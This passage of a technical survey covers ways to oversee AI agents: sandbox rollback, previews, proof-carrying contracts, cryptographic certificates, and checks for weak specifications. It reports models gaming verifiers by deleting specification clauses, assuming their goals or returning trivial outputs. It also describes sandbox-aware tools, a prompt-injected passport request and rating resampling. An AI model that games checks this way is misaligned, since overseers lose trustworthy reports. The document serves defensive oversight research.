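Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. Without protection, all 45 ended with a forbidden effect, and Cordon stopped every one before it committed. The researchers also imitated nine existing kinds of defence and tried each on five of the workflows. Across those 45 trials, the imitations stopped the forbidden effect in 14, noticed it too late in five and missed it in 26. But the researchers built the workflows around five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, so the perfect score shows that the mechanism works, not that the rules would cover whatever an agent might do. Agents scored about the same with and without Cordon on parts of two standard benchmarks, so it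 didn't seem to interfere with ordinary work.

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes an earlier, simpler prototype from December 2025. It runs read-only commands at once, refuses a list of destructive ones, and copies the whole project folder before running anything else. It handled all 80 test attempts correctly, but it rolls back only if the command reports failure. A command that successfully deletes the source code reports success, so the prototype would commit the deletion in the `make clean` example. It is still useful for commands that crash halfway.

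Copying a 250-megabyte project raised the time to install a package from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, but these timings work out to 39%. Cordon's rollback took a median of 4 milliseconds, largely because Cordon does most of its bookkeeping before anything goes wrong. Running the faulty step, rolling it back and checking that work could resume took a median of 179 milliseconds in total.

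Programmers often use Git, which records versions of a project's files, to undo an agent's work. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences, mostly because it ignores files Git isn't tracking, and the task could not resume properly in any of 15 trials. A more thorough Git clean-up worked in 12 trials but failed when the agent had changed a file's permissions, which Git doesn't fully record. With Cordon, the task resumed properly in all 15.

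Even a perfect copy of the files omits the state of running processes. If an agent changes a server's settings and restarts it, restoring the settings file leaves the server running with the new settings in memory. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that rolling back only the files leaves them inconsistent with the running processes. A snapshot of a complete virtual machine avoids this, but takes 0.2 to 2 seconds, compared with 10 to 100 milliseconds for a snapshot of the files.

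### Messages, payments and other effects outside the sandbox

Restoring a snapshot can't unsend an email. CAPER cuts off the network, so a command can try to send data but can't succeed. Reading a secret is also irreversible if the agent's model runs on another company's servers, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent reads a sensitive file for the first time.

An agent that books travel or issues refunds eventually has to affect the outside world. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts such effects by whether they can be undone or delayed. In its example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them if a later step fails, but it holds the email until the whole transaction commits. In a test, it released all 500 emails that should have gone out and none of the 500 that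 should not have.

This depends on whether someone has classified each tool correctly. If the email tool is wrongly labelled as reversible, Atomix will send the message at once. Cancelling a hotel booking also doesn't always undo its effects, since the hotel may charge a fee and other customers may have found the room taken in the meantime.

Holding an action back also keeps the agent from seeing its result. When Atomix queues an email, the agent receives only a notice that it has been queued. After a payment, the next step might need the bank's answer, so the transaction would have to end at the payment. And because no trial run has taken place, a checker can examine only the request, not its consequences. Before a refund goes out, for example, it can confirm that the amount is no more than the ticket price and that the account belongs to the passenger.

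*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes some outside effects automatically reversible. Before an agent changes a database, it saves the old contents of the affected rows and notes which rows are new. To roll back, it restores the old contents and deletes the new rows, working backwards from the latest change. It also restores local files and running processes to the same moment. On 50 database tasks, this added 3% to the total time. Planarian refuses any request it has no way to reverse, which is the right default for an overseer. The only outside effects the prototype can reverse are changes to SQL databases.

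### Previews in infrastructure tools

Engineers who manage servers have long previewed changes before making them, which takes fewer resources than a trial run. Terraform, a tool made by HashiCorp, creates and changes servers, networks and databases to match a configuration file. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, a plan reads the current state of the real systems, compares it with the configuration and lists the changes needed to make them match, without carrying them out.

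The list ends with a count such as "4 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy". An overseer could require the last number to be zero before accepting an agent's change, a check as mechanical as the rule about `build/`. This check would stop an agent from deleting the ticket database but not from opening it to the whole internet, because that counts as a change.

A plan is a prediction, but it is better informed than a language model's guess because the program that makes it will also carry out the changes. The plan marks values that don't exist yet, such as a new server's identifier, as "known after apply". More importantly, the changes haven't run yet, so the plan may show that Terraform will create a server, but not that the server's start-up script will delete old backups. The cloud provider may also reject a step after earlier ones have taken effect.

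As with formatters and refactoring tools, the overseer has to control Terraform's settings. One option skips checking the current state of the real systems, which HashiCorp warns can make the plan incomplete or incorrect.

### Changes between the trial and the commit

An action that was harmless in the trial may be harmful a minute later. Suppose an agent's clean-up script deletes every file in a shared folder that nobody has opened this year. The trial lists 200 files and the overseer approves. If a colleague then copies in some old files that they need, running the script again on the real folder may delete those too.

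Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) argues that many defences for agents don't address it, because they are designed as if nothing changes between one tool call and the next. The gap between check and use is longer for agents than for most software, since a model may run for several seconds before it acts.

Part of the solution is to commit the result the overseer inspected instead of running the action again. CAPER runs each command once and, if the model allows it, keeps the resulting state. Terraform can save a plan to a file and later carry out exactly those steps. HashiCorp recommends checking the final plan again if other people may have changed the systems since an earlier preview.

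Keeping the inspected result is enough if nobody else can touch the state, as in CAPER's container. On shared data, the system also has to confirm that what the trial relied on is still true:

for every item *r* that the action read, version_now(*r*) = version_trial(*r*).

If any version differs, the system discards the trial and starts again. Atomix does this when another transaction has updated something the agent read. The system has to compare the versions and commit in a single step, since otherwise the data could change in between.

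Many services offer no way to try an action in a sandbox first. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes the problem for agents that use a web browser. The agent looks at a page and decides where to click, but the page may have changed by the time it clicks. Checking the page again immediately before the click shortens this delay but can't eliminate it.

Rollbacks can go wrong for the same reason. Suppose a train has 40 free seats and an agent wrongly raises the number to 50. A passenger then buys a ticket, which lowers it to 49. The rollback restores the saved value of 40, but only 39 seats are free, so the railway could sell one seat too many. Guo and colleagues rule this out by assuming that nobody else changes the data the agent uses, which is reasonable for a private test database but not for a live ticket system.

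### What one run can show

Differential fuzzing needs thousands of runs because it is used to establish how a program behaves on inputs nobody has tested. The overseer needs to inspect only one trial run if the system commits the state that run produced, because the command is not run again.

That argument fails if the system runs the action again outside the sandbox. The second run may differ because of the date, a random number or the presence of a network. For example, a script that downloads instructions and follows them will stop at the download if the sandbox has no network, so the trial never reaches the harmful part. A tool might also detect the sandbox and behave well only there. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their benchmarks includes an attacker who adapts to CAPER in this way.

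The argument also doesn't cover anything the action leaves behind to run later. A command might schedule the ticket archive to be deleted next Sunday. Nothing is deleted during the trial, so a rule against deleting files will accept the command. The record does show that the schedule changed, and a stricter rule could reject every such change by default. But agents mainly write code, and almost every file they save will run later. A trial of the command that saves a program shows only that the file now exists, so the overseer still has to check the program itself or run a new trial each time somebody uses it.

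## Requiring the agent to supply a proof

When an agent saves a program for later use, a trial run of the save can't show what the program will do. But the overseer could refuse the program unless the agent also sends a proof that it is safe. George Necula proposed this in 1997 for computers that receive code from sources they don't trust, and called it proof-carrying code. It works in four steps:

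1. The recipient publishes a safety rule, such as "the program reads only from its own table".
2. The producer writes the program and finds a proof that it obeys the rule.
3. The recipient scans the program and works out the proof obligation for it.
4. A small checker tests whether the proof establishes that obligation. If it does, the program runs.

Suppose the program adds up 100 fares stored in rows 0 to 99. It starts with *i* = 0, and as long as *i* < 100, it reads row *i* and then adds 1 to *i*. The producer has to prove that the program never reads outside the table. The key to the proof is an invariant, 0 ≤ *i* ≤ 100, which holds before and after every pass through the loop. The checker has to confirm only three facts:

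- The invariant holds at the start, because 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 100.
- Whenever the program reads a row, the invariant and the condition *i* < 100 together put *i* between 0 and 99.
- Adding 1 to such an *i* gives a number between 1 and 100, so the invariant still holds.

This would be enough even for a table with a billion rows. The hard part is finding the invariant, which in a real program may involve dozens of variables.

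The recipient can let a producer it doesn't trust propose the invariant. If the producer proposes the false invariant 0 ≤ *i* ≤ 50, the check fails because adding 1 to 50 gives 51. If it proposes only *i* ≤ 100, which is true but too weak, the check fails because the invariant doesn't rule out a negative *i* when the program reads a row. The recipient also works out itself what must be proved, so the producer can't get a dangerous program accepted by attaching a valid proof about a harmless one.

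This arrangement also makes Rice's theorem less of an obstacle, because the checker doesn't have to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. A more capable producer will find proofs for more programs, and the recipient can accept them without changing the checker or trusting the producer more.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

For most of the time since 1997, finding the proofs took too much expert work for ordinary software, but that is changing. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude has proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the formal-methods company Theorem.

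The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source software. Its tests reach a library through entry points, small functions that pass each test input to the library's code. The proofs cover 239 of these entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For each test program *p*, the property is roughly

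for every input *x* smaller than 64 MB, *p*(*x*) exits normally,

which rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions. An assertion is a condition that a programmer has written into the code and expects always to hold.

The proof covers every possible input below 64 MB. A fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them, because their number has more than 150 million digits.

The property is still narrow, because a file-compression library that returned the wrong file without crashing would satisfy it. The proofs also cover each library only as the test programs use it, so an application that calls the same functions in a different order might still crash. They apply only to single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most laptops and servers use other processors, for which a compiler produces different instructions.

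The restriction to RISC-V may not last. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof for a complete Linux program on x86, the type of processor in most servers. Leip believes the proof, produced by combining AI models with expert guidance, is the first of its kind to be published. Like Claude's proofs, it concerns the compiled program, so the compiler doesn't need to be trusted.

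The proofs reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) are 900 times as long as the original proof of seL4, but length is a poor measure of assurance. The seL4 proof shows that the code does what its specification requires, which is a much stronger guarantee than not crashing.

The work also exposed bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and in some cases Claude had to patch a library before it could prove the property. An overseer should review those patches separately, because a proof that the patched library never crashes doesn't show that the patch left its other behaviour unchanged.

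### A contract for an agent's actions

An agent can also supply a proof for an action, such as a payment or an email. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) presents a system for this called PC2, released in October 2026. The agent works as usual, but it must attach a proof to each tool call that the call will respect an agreed contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and then makes the call. The agent has no other way to act on anything the contract protects.

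In the paper's main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family can't inspect the agency's agent, which might favour hotels that pay the agency a commission. The contract has three clauses:

- The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- It may send the passport only to the designated consulate.
- It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

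The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's 300-euro fee. It pays the agency only when the agent proves that it has confirmed bookings for all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa. The family can't withhold the money at that point. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass without this proof, the Airlock refunds the fee to the family.

Formally, a contract consists of six parts, (Σ, C, View, 𝒯, ctrl, stop):

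- Σ is the set of possible states. A state records facts such as how much money the agent has committed and who has received the passport.
- C is the constraint. C(*s*) is true if state *s* respects every clause.
- View(*s*) is the part of the state that the agent can see. Here it leaves out the contents of the passport.
- 𝒯 is the set of tools the agent may use, such as `book` and `sendPassport`.
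- ctrl is a control step that the Airlock runs by itself between the agent's calls, for example to end the contract before its deadline.
- stop tests whether the contract is inactive, either because it has not started or because it has ended.

Every tool also has a model, D_T(*i*, *s*, *s*′), which is true if a call to tool *T* with input *i*, starting in state *s*, might pass through state *s*′. The model has to cover states halfway through the call, failed calls, and changes that other people make during the call. It can include states that never occur, but if it leaves out one that does, a proof based on it may be worthless.

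### What the agent has to prove

A call is admissible in state *s* if two conditions hold:

- there is at least one state *s*′ for which D_T(*i*, *s*, *s*′) is true, and
- C(*s*′) is true for every such *s*′.

Without the requirement for at least one state, a call that the model doesn't cover would pass automatically, just as any two programs passed under the impossible precondition *a* < *b* and *b* < *a*.

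The agent sees only a view *v*, and several states may look the same to it. The proof obligation is therefore

for every active state *s* with View(*s*) = *v* and C(*s*), the call is admissible in *s*.

In other words, the agent must show that the call is safe in every permitted state that it can't rule out. A call then goes through these steps:

1. The Airlock shows the agent the current view.
2. The agent chooses a tool and an input, and writes a proof or gets one from a separate proving program.
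3. The Airlock works out the obligation from the contract, the tool's model and the view.
4. The proof checker Lean tests the proof. It must not allow escape hatches, which would let the agent assume the conclusion.
5. If the proof is valid, the Airlock makes that call once. If not, nothing runs, and the agent gets the reason and can try again.

The state may change while the agent is looking for a proof, which is the time-of-check to time-of-use problem again. To handle this, PC2 has the agent state how many control steps, *n*, may take place between the view and the call. The proof has to cover every state reachable within *n* steps, and the request expires after that. A larger *n* gives the agent more time but usually makes the statement harder to prove. The Airlock also refuses a proof based on a view from before the agent's last call.

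Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with a dishonest agent. It tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission but has no rating. The statement it would have to prove is false, so it can't produce a valid proof. Later it reads an email with instructions to send the passport to an unknown address, and its attempt to do so fails for the same reason. The Airlock doesn't have to detect the commission or the prompt injection.

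### Spending from a 2,000-euro budget

Suppose the agent has booked the first night at a well-rated hotel and committed 900 euros. Each booking has a cap *m*, the most it can cost including fees. For the budget, the important part of the model of `book` is

*s*.spent ≤ *s*′.spent ≤ *s*.spent + *m*.

The agent now wants to book the second night with a cap of 700 euros. Every state in the model has between 900 and 1,600 euros committed, so the agent can prove that the total stays within 2,000.

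With 1,600 euros committed, the agent tries to book the third night with a cap of 500. The model now includes a state with 2,100 euros committed, which exceeds the budget, so no valid proof exists. The Airlock would refuse this call even if the hotel charged only 350 euros, because the model allows for the full 500. The agent could instead look for a room with a cap of 400, which would bring the total to exactly 2,000.

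A limit on each payment would be a poor way to enforce the budget. To keep three bookings within 2,000 euros, the limit could be no higher than about 666 euros. That would block the bookings at 900 and 700 euros, although the whole trip fits the budget. It would also let the agent exceed the budget by making a fourth payment, since four payments of 666 euros come to 2,664 euros.

Even with a lower limit on each payment, many small payments can exceed the budget. If the limit is 10 euros, 201 payments of 10 euros are still too many. Under the rule on the total, the agent can make 200 such payments but can't prove that the 201st would stay within the budget.

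The same reasoning covers an agent that pays through two companies. If *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the amounts recorded as committed through each, and the actual charges *a*₁ and *a*₂ never exceed them, then

*a*₁ + *a*₂ ≤ *b*₁ + *b*₂ ≤ 2,000.

Giving each company its own 2,000-euro limit would allow the agent to spend 4,000.

Ciliberto and colleagues also prove that the obligation is no stricter than necessary. Any other rule that guarantees the contract using the same tool models and view would block every call that the obligation blocks. So the agent can spend the money in any order and change its plans after each result.

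However, this budget doesn't need proofs, because a few lines of ordinary code could keep a running total and refuse any booking that might exceed it. Proofs become more useful when no program can decide a clause in every case. Suppose the railway lets an agent install new pricing functions provided they never return a negative fare. By Rice's theorem, no program can test this correctly for every function. But an agent may well be able to prove it for the function it has written, and the Airlock can check that proof.

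The budget clause also doesn't make the agent plan well. After spending 1,600 euros on two nights, it may find that no suitable hotel has a room for 400 euros. The trip then fails although the agent has respected every clause. The family gets back the 300-euro fee, but not necessarily the money for the two hotels.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

PC2's basic guarantee is that, once the contract has started,

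C(*s*(τ)) holds at every moment τ until the contract closes,

where *s*(τ) is the state at time τ. This is true for every agent and every sequence of requests and attempted proofs.

The control step starts the contract only in a state that satisfies C. Each later operation is either a control step or a call by the agent. The designers prove in advance that control steps preserve C, and the agent must prove the same of each of its calls. Both proofs cover the states during the operation as well as the one at its end. Each operation therefore begins in a state that satisfies C and never leaves the permitted states.

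The argument depends on four assumptions:

- **Sound checking:** if the checker accepts a proof of a statement, the statement is true.
- **Coverage:** the models include every state that can really occur. If E_T(*i*, *s*, *s*′) means that a call can actually reach *s*′, then E_T(*i*, *s*, *s*′) ⇒ D_T(*i*, *s*, *s*′) for every call the model covers.
- **Control:** the control step starts the contract only in a permitted state, and never breaks a clause afterwards.
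- **Execution:** the Airlock runs one operation at a time, and the call it makes is exactly the one that the proof was about.

These give a guarantee about recorded states, but the family cares about its actual money and passport. Let *w* be the state of the world, and let ρ(*w*, *s*) mean that the record *s* describes it correctly. Two more assumptions connect them:

- **Fidelity:** ρ(*w*, *s*) is true when the contract starts and remains true during every operation.
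- **Adequacy:** ρ(*w*, *s*) and C(*s*) together imply Safe(*w*), where Safe is the protection that the parties want.

With these, Safe(*w*(τ)) also holds at every moment until the contract closes. No proof checker can confirm that the tool models match the world, so someone has to establish that separately.

The last assumption is isolation, which means the agent can act only through the Airlock. If it had direct access to the mailbox, it could forward the passport without a proof, or delete a message while a tool was reading it. The models would then have to include everything that particular agent might do. With isolation, the designers can study each tool once, without the agent, and use the results for any agent.

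None of the assumptions depends on the agent's honesty. But the guarantee covers only safety, so an agent that never does anything would also satisfy the contract. Deadlines are an exception. If the contract requires *t* ≤ *d*, where *t* is the time and *d* the deadline, the control step has to start ending the contract early enough to meet the deadline.

### Clauses that need a judgement

Some contract clauses depend on judgments that no formula captures, such as whether a hotel suits a family. For these clauses, PC2 has the parties appoint an expert when they sign. The expert can be a person, but in the travel contract it is a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, which rates hotels from photos and reviews. The Airlock records the rating, and the clause refers to the record. To book a hotel, the agent has to prove that the hotel's recorded rating is at least 7.

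The proof doesn't show that the hotel is good. The parties have to trust the model's judgement, the wording of the prompt and the evidence the model receives. For instance, a hotel could write its description to get a high rating from the model.

The agent could also ask repeatedly until it gets the answer it wants. If the model gives a poor hotel a 7 or higher one time in ten, the chance of at least one such rating in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. To prevent this, the Airlock returns the recorded rating whenever the agent asks about the same hotel with the same evidence. But an agent that can choose the photos could submit a new selection each time. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the contract specify the evidence and limit the number of attempts, and that the parties test the expert on misleading examples before signing.

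An expert's mistakes affect only the clauses that use its answers. A misleading description might lead the agent to book the family a bad hotel, but it can't make the agent exceed the budget or send the passport to a stranger. That is an advantage over a system where one model judges every action as a whole.

### What PC2 has shown so far

Ciliberto and colleagues have formalised PC2 in Lean 4. Their repository contains the definitions and machine-checked proofs, matches them to the results in the paper and states the assumptions. This is good evidence that the argument has no logical gap, but it doesn't show that agents can get much done under such a contract. The paper proposes an evaluation with real agents but doesn't report one, and the proofs in its travel example are only schematic.

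The proposed evaluation would measure whether contracts capture what people want, whether agents can find proofs before their requests expire, and how much the whole system costs. It would count rejected calls and completed tasks as well as violations, because a system that rejects every call would never violate a contract.

Agents could probably write the proofs in the travel example, because Lean can do simple arithmetic and check short lists of cases automatically. Writing the contract and the tool models may be harder. The researchers propose reusable modules so that this work doesn't have to be repeated for every contract. A payment module, for example, would include its tools, their models and a proved limit on what each payment can cost, and contracts with different budgets could all use it.

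When modules are combined, the payment module's model has to allow for charges that arrive while the agent isn't using that module. For example, a hotel may collect an earlier payment while the agent is making a new booking. If a combination of modules causes effects that neither model includes, the separate proofs no longer apply.

### Certificates that keep the data private

A checker like the Airlock has to see the facts that a proof is about, but sometimes the overseer shouldn't see them. For example, an auditor might want to confirm that none of last month's refunds exceeded the ticket price without reading the passengers' records. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, June 2026) proposes a method for such cases. The agent sends a short cryptographic certificate that its action satisfies a formal policy. The overseer can check the certificate without repeating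 the agent's computation and, optionally, without seeing the private data.

The method first turns the policy into arithmetic, so that a statement is true exactly when its value is 0:

- The statement *t* = *t*′ becomes (*t* − *t*′)².
- "A and B" becomes the sum of their values. Neither value can be negative, so the sum is 0 only if both are.
- "A or B" becomes the product, which is 0 if either value is.
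- A range check, such as "the total is at most 2,000", has the value 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false.

Suppose an agent has paid 900, 700 and 400 euros and reports a total of 2,000. The value is (2,000 − 900 − 700 − 400)² = 0, and the range check adds 0, so the report is valid. If the agent reported 1,900 instead, the value would be (−100)² = 10,000, and the report would be invalid.

A longer computation becomes a table with a column for each step. In Gabbay's example, 2² = 4, the table must also include 2⁰ = 1 and 2¹ = 2, and each later step must point to the step it came from. A table that contains only 2² = 4 fails the check, although the answer is right, because the evidence for it is missing.

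The overseer can avoid reading the whole table by treating each row as a polynomial. A row of a million numbers determines a polynomial of degree below a million, and two different polynomials of that degree can agree at fewer than a million points. If the overseer compares two different polynomials at one point chosen at random from 2¹²⁸ possibilities, the chance that they agree is less than one in 10³².

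In a typical proof system, the agent first commits to its polynomials by sending a cryptographic fingerprint of them, so that it cannot change them later. The overseer then checks the polynomials' values at a few random points. With further precautions, these values reveal nothing about the private data.

Gabbay designed the translation to be easy to follow, and a practical version would differ. Most of these proof systems calculate with remainders after division by a large prime, where a sum of squares can be 0 even if the squares aren't. With the prime 5, for example, 1² + 2² leaves a remainder of 0.

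The main burden falls on the agent, because producing a certificate has typically taken thousands of times as much computation as the work it certifies. That may be acceptable for a list of payments but not for a large program. The overseer also has to take more on trust than with an ordinary proof checker, because the certificate depends on cryptographic assumptions and leaves a tiny chance of error.

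This kind of certificate covers a finite table of data, such as the payments an agent has already made, whereas the Airlock's obligation covers everything that might happen during the next payment. The certificate also shows only that the agent has some data that satisfies the policy. An agent could invent a list of small refunds and produce a valid certificate for it, so the auditor needs a way to check that the certificate is based on the real records, such as a fingerprint of those records signed by the railway's bank.

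## Passing a check without meeting its purpose

Suppose the railway asks an agent for a function that sorts a list of fares, and the overseer will accept the function if the agent proves that its output is in order:

for all positions *i* < *j*, out[*i*] ≤ out[*j*].

The agent submits a function that ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two positions to compare, so the statement is true, and the agent's short proof of it is correct.

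The specification should also have required the output to contain the same elements as the input. This is easy to get slightly wrong. If it only requires every fare in the input to appear in the output and vice versa, a function may turn [30, 10, 30] into [10, 30], and one of the two tickets that cost 30 disappears. The repaired specification has to count copies. For every value *v*,

count(*v*, out) = count(*v*, in).

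Only one list of numbers is in order and has the right number of copies of each value, so a function that satisfies both rules sorts correctly.

The empty list came with a valid proof, but the statement it proved was too weak. The checker was right to accept the proof, and a better checker would have accepted it too. This is a problem for a weak overseer, who can rely on the checker to verify the proof but still has to judge whether the statement is strong enough.

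### Facts assumed instead of proved

Proof languages let programmers use some statements without proof because programs depend on facts about hardware and outside libraries that nobody can prove from the code. In Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, a programmer can mark a statement with `assume`, and Verus then treats it as true. An agent could assume the statement it was supposed to prove, or a contradiction, from which every statement follows. Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026), in *TLA-Verus*, point out that Verus still reports no errors in such cases. The agent has then proved only that the output meets its specification if the assumption holds, which may be useless.

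Di, Chen and colleagues (2026) often saw this when they trained models, particularly small ones, to write Verus proofs for *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*. A total ban on escape hatches would also block the legitimate ones. Strelbytska and colleagues instead compare the agent's submission with the original task and reject any new escape hatch. A short program can do this without analyzing the proof. It will sometimes reject a reasonable assumption, which a person can then approve.

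An assumption can also openly mark unfinished work. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) used Claude to specify and verify a doubly linked list, in which each item links to the next and previous items. The first version relied on 75 assumptions. Later versions replaced 64 of them with proofs, but Claude could not remove the last 11, even with its library of proved facts. All 11 concern the same gap between the chain of links in memory and the abstract sequence in the specification.

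Verus's final report on the list showed 45 items verified and no errors. Someone who read only that line would think the proof was complete. An overseer should therefore ask for the number of assumptions along with the result, and treat each assumption as part of the trusted base.

### Changes to the specification

An agent can also make its task easier by changing what it has to prove. Di and colleagues found that this was the most common kind of cheating. In one of their examples, a model deleted the keyword that introduces the results a function must guarantee, which turned those guarantees into preconditions. The proof then succeeded easily because the model could assume what it had been asked to prove.

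Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, conclude that a sound verifier is "necessary but not sufficient" when an agent can edit the file that contains the theorem. The agent might weaken or remove the theorem, and the file would still pass.

The simplest defence is to prevent the agent from editing the specification. Strelbytska and colleagues did this for part of their test of eleven models. For 40 long tasks, each in two versions, the model returned only the proof, and the testing software inserted it into the original file. For 150 short exercises from an older benchmark, the model returned the whole file, so it could have changed any part of it, including the specification.

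The researchers then examined the attempts at tasks that a model failed all three times. On the short exercises, 5% of these attempts ended with a proof that verified only because the model had edited the task's code or specification. On the two versions of the long tasks, the figures were 1% and 0%. The difference is in the expected direction, but the tasks also differ in length and subject, so the comparison doesn't isolate the defence's effect.

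The 5% is a share of attempts at tasks that a model never solved, not of all attempts. The rate also varied a lot between models. Of GPT-5.6-terra's 66 attempts at short exercises it never solved, 27% ended with such an edit. Claude Opus 5 had only three such attempts, and none ended that way. Some of these edits may have been sincere, since a model that believed the task was missing an assumption would add it in the same way.

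When an agent needs to edit the whole file, for instance to add helper theorems, a program can compare the specification before and after. Strelbytska and colleagues' tool parses both versions and allows new proof material, but requires every function's signature, conditions and executable code to stay the same. Di and colleagues compute a fingerprint of each function's specification and reject the file if any fingerprint changes.

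Kan and colleagues used checks like these when they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to prove 4,257 theorems from Iris, a library for verifying concurrent programs. After each turn, their software confirmed that the target theorem was still there and no weaker than before, and that the agent had proved it. It also blocked edits that added an axiom, a statement that the proof checker accepts without proof. The agent proved all 4,257 theorems, 79% of them at the first attempt. Human experts had already written the theorem statements and the agent only had to supply new proofs, so there is little reason to worry that the theorems are too weak.

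These defences fail if the agent can approve its own work. In Strelbytska and colleagues' main system, the proving agent, a reviewing agent and the program that accepts finished proofs run under separate user accounts. Only the acceptance program's account can change the accepted version. The program also keeps a signed log of every verdict, which the proving agent can read but not alter.

### Statements that hold trivially

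A specification can be empty even if nobody has tampered with it. Strelbytska and colleagues collected 16,459 properties that engineers had published in TLA+, a language for describing how a system may move from one state to the next. They translated the properties into Verus in two ways, with an ordinary program and with a language model. Because translation can lose whatever made a property hard to satisfy, they ran Verus on each translated property with an empty proof. If Verus accepts an empty proof, the statement needed no argument to show it was true.

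This happened with 145 of the 6,070 properties that the program translated (2.4%) and 1,235 of the 13,608 that the language model translated and judged provable (9.1%). The two groups contain different properties, so the program may not be the better translator. Some of the statements may be easy but still worth having. But the test takes almost no effort, and an overseer could reasonably send every statement that fails it to a person.

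The test doesn't catch every empty statement. One of the published specifications described how a group of servers elects a leader, and the property to prove was that no two servers ever lead in the same term. The proving agent first declared the property false and described ten steps that would produce two leaders. The reviewing agent retraced the steps and found that the first was impossible, because the specification required the set of messages to equal two different sets at the same time. As a result, a group of three or more servers could never do anything.

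The proving agent then proved the property. The proof is correct, but it provides no useful evidence about elections, because no server in a group of two or more could become a candidate. The same specification also required that some server eventually become leader, which fails in every group of three or more. As with the travel contract, a system that does nothing satisfies any rule that only forbids bad events. Adding a requirement that something useful happens is a good way to expose such a system.

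A guarantee about a function's result holds trivially if the function never returns. Di and colleagues found model-written programs that passed because they contained an endless loop. Verus now requires evidence that every loop ends, usually a quantity that shrinks with each pass and can't shrink forever.

### Trying a specification on broken programs

Weak specifications are common even when everyone is trying to write good ones. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) assembled 12,504 formal specifications, many of which language models had translated from other languages or English descriptions. Models then had to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The researchers rejected any solution that bypassed the proof or changed the specification.

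The researchers also read a small random sample of the successful solutions. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poorly translated ones, so in nearly a quarter of the sampled solutions the proof was valid but didn't establish the property originally intended. The researchers found no further cheating in the sample. When a specification allowed a trivial solution, the models sometimes gave one, which was correct under the specification they received.

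An overseer can look for weak specifications by writing programs that are deliberately wrong and testing whether the specification rejects them. This is the reverse of ordinary testing, because the programs' faults are known and the specification is in doubt. For sorting, with the input [30, 10, 30], the results are:

| Output of the broken program | "In order" | "In order, with the same values" | "In order, with the same number of each value" |
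|---|---|---|---|
| [ ] | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [10, 30] | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| [10, 10, 30] | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| [30, 10, 30] | rejects | rejects | rejects |

The first specification accepts three of the four wrong outputs, and the second still accepts two. A single input on which the output breaks a rule is enough to reject a program, so no proof is needed. The overseer only has to recognise a few wrong answers, not know how to sort.

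The overseer should also try at least one correct program, because no program can satisfy a contradictory specification, so such a specification would reject every broken program and pass this test perfectly. The test also covers only the mistakes that somebody thought to include, which is the same reason a test suite can miss changed behaviour.

### Comparing independent formalisations

Another way to test a specification is to have two models write it separately from the same description. Suppose the railway's policy allows refunds "within 30 days". One model might write *d* < 30 and the other *d* ≤ 30, where *d* is the number of days since the purchase. A solver can find that the two formulas give different results at *d* = 30. The railway's staff can then settle what the policy means without reading either formula.

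*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) measured how often models agree in this way, using 96 descriptions of who may take part in a clinical trial, with numerical requirements such as a minimum age. One model turned each description into a formal condition. The other read the same description and wrote a program to decide who was eligible, without seeing the first model's numbers. A verifier then checked whether the program always gave the same answer as the condition.

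| Model that wrote the condition | Model that wrote the program | Agreed | One left something out | Contradicted each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 22.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 61.5% | 24.2% |

Even two copies of the same model disagreed on two in five descriptions. They agreed on 79% of descriptions with up to three conditions but on only two of the 13 with eight or more. Longer specifications would also be more tiring for a person to check.

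Part of the disagreement comes from the study's design. Maji told the first model to read the text literally and the second to work out what the doctors probably intended, so the two could differ without either making a mistake. Each model also had only one attempt. These numbers therefore probably overstate how often two careful formalisations of the same text would conflict, and they don't establish that newer models are worse at the task.

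In the pairing with the lowest agreement, one of the 13 agreements was false. The second model's program called the first model's condition instead of working out its own, so the two could not disagree. Maji found this by searching the program for the name of the condition, and the agreement rate fell to 13.2%. Comparing formalisations is useful only if the overseer keeps them separate.

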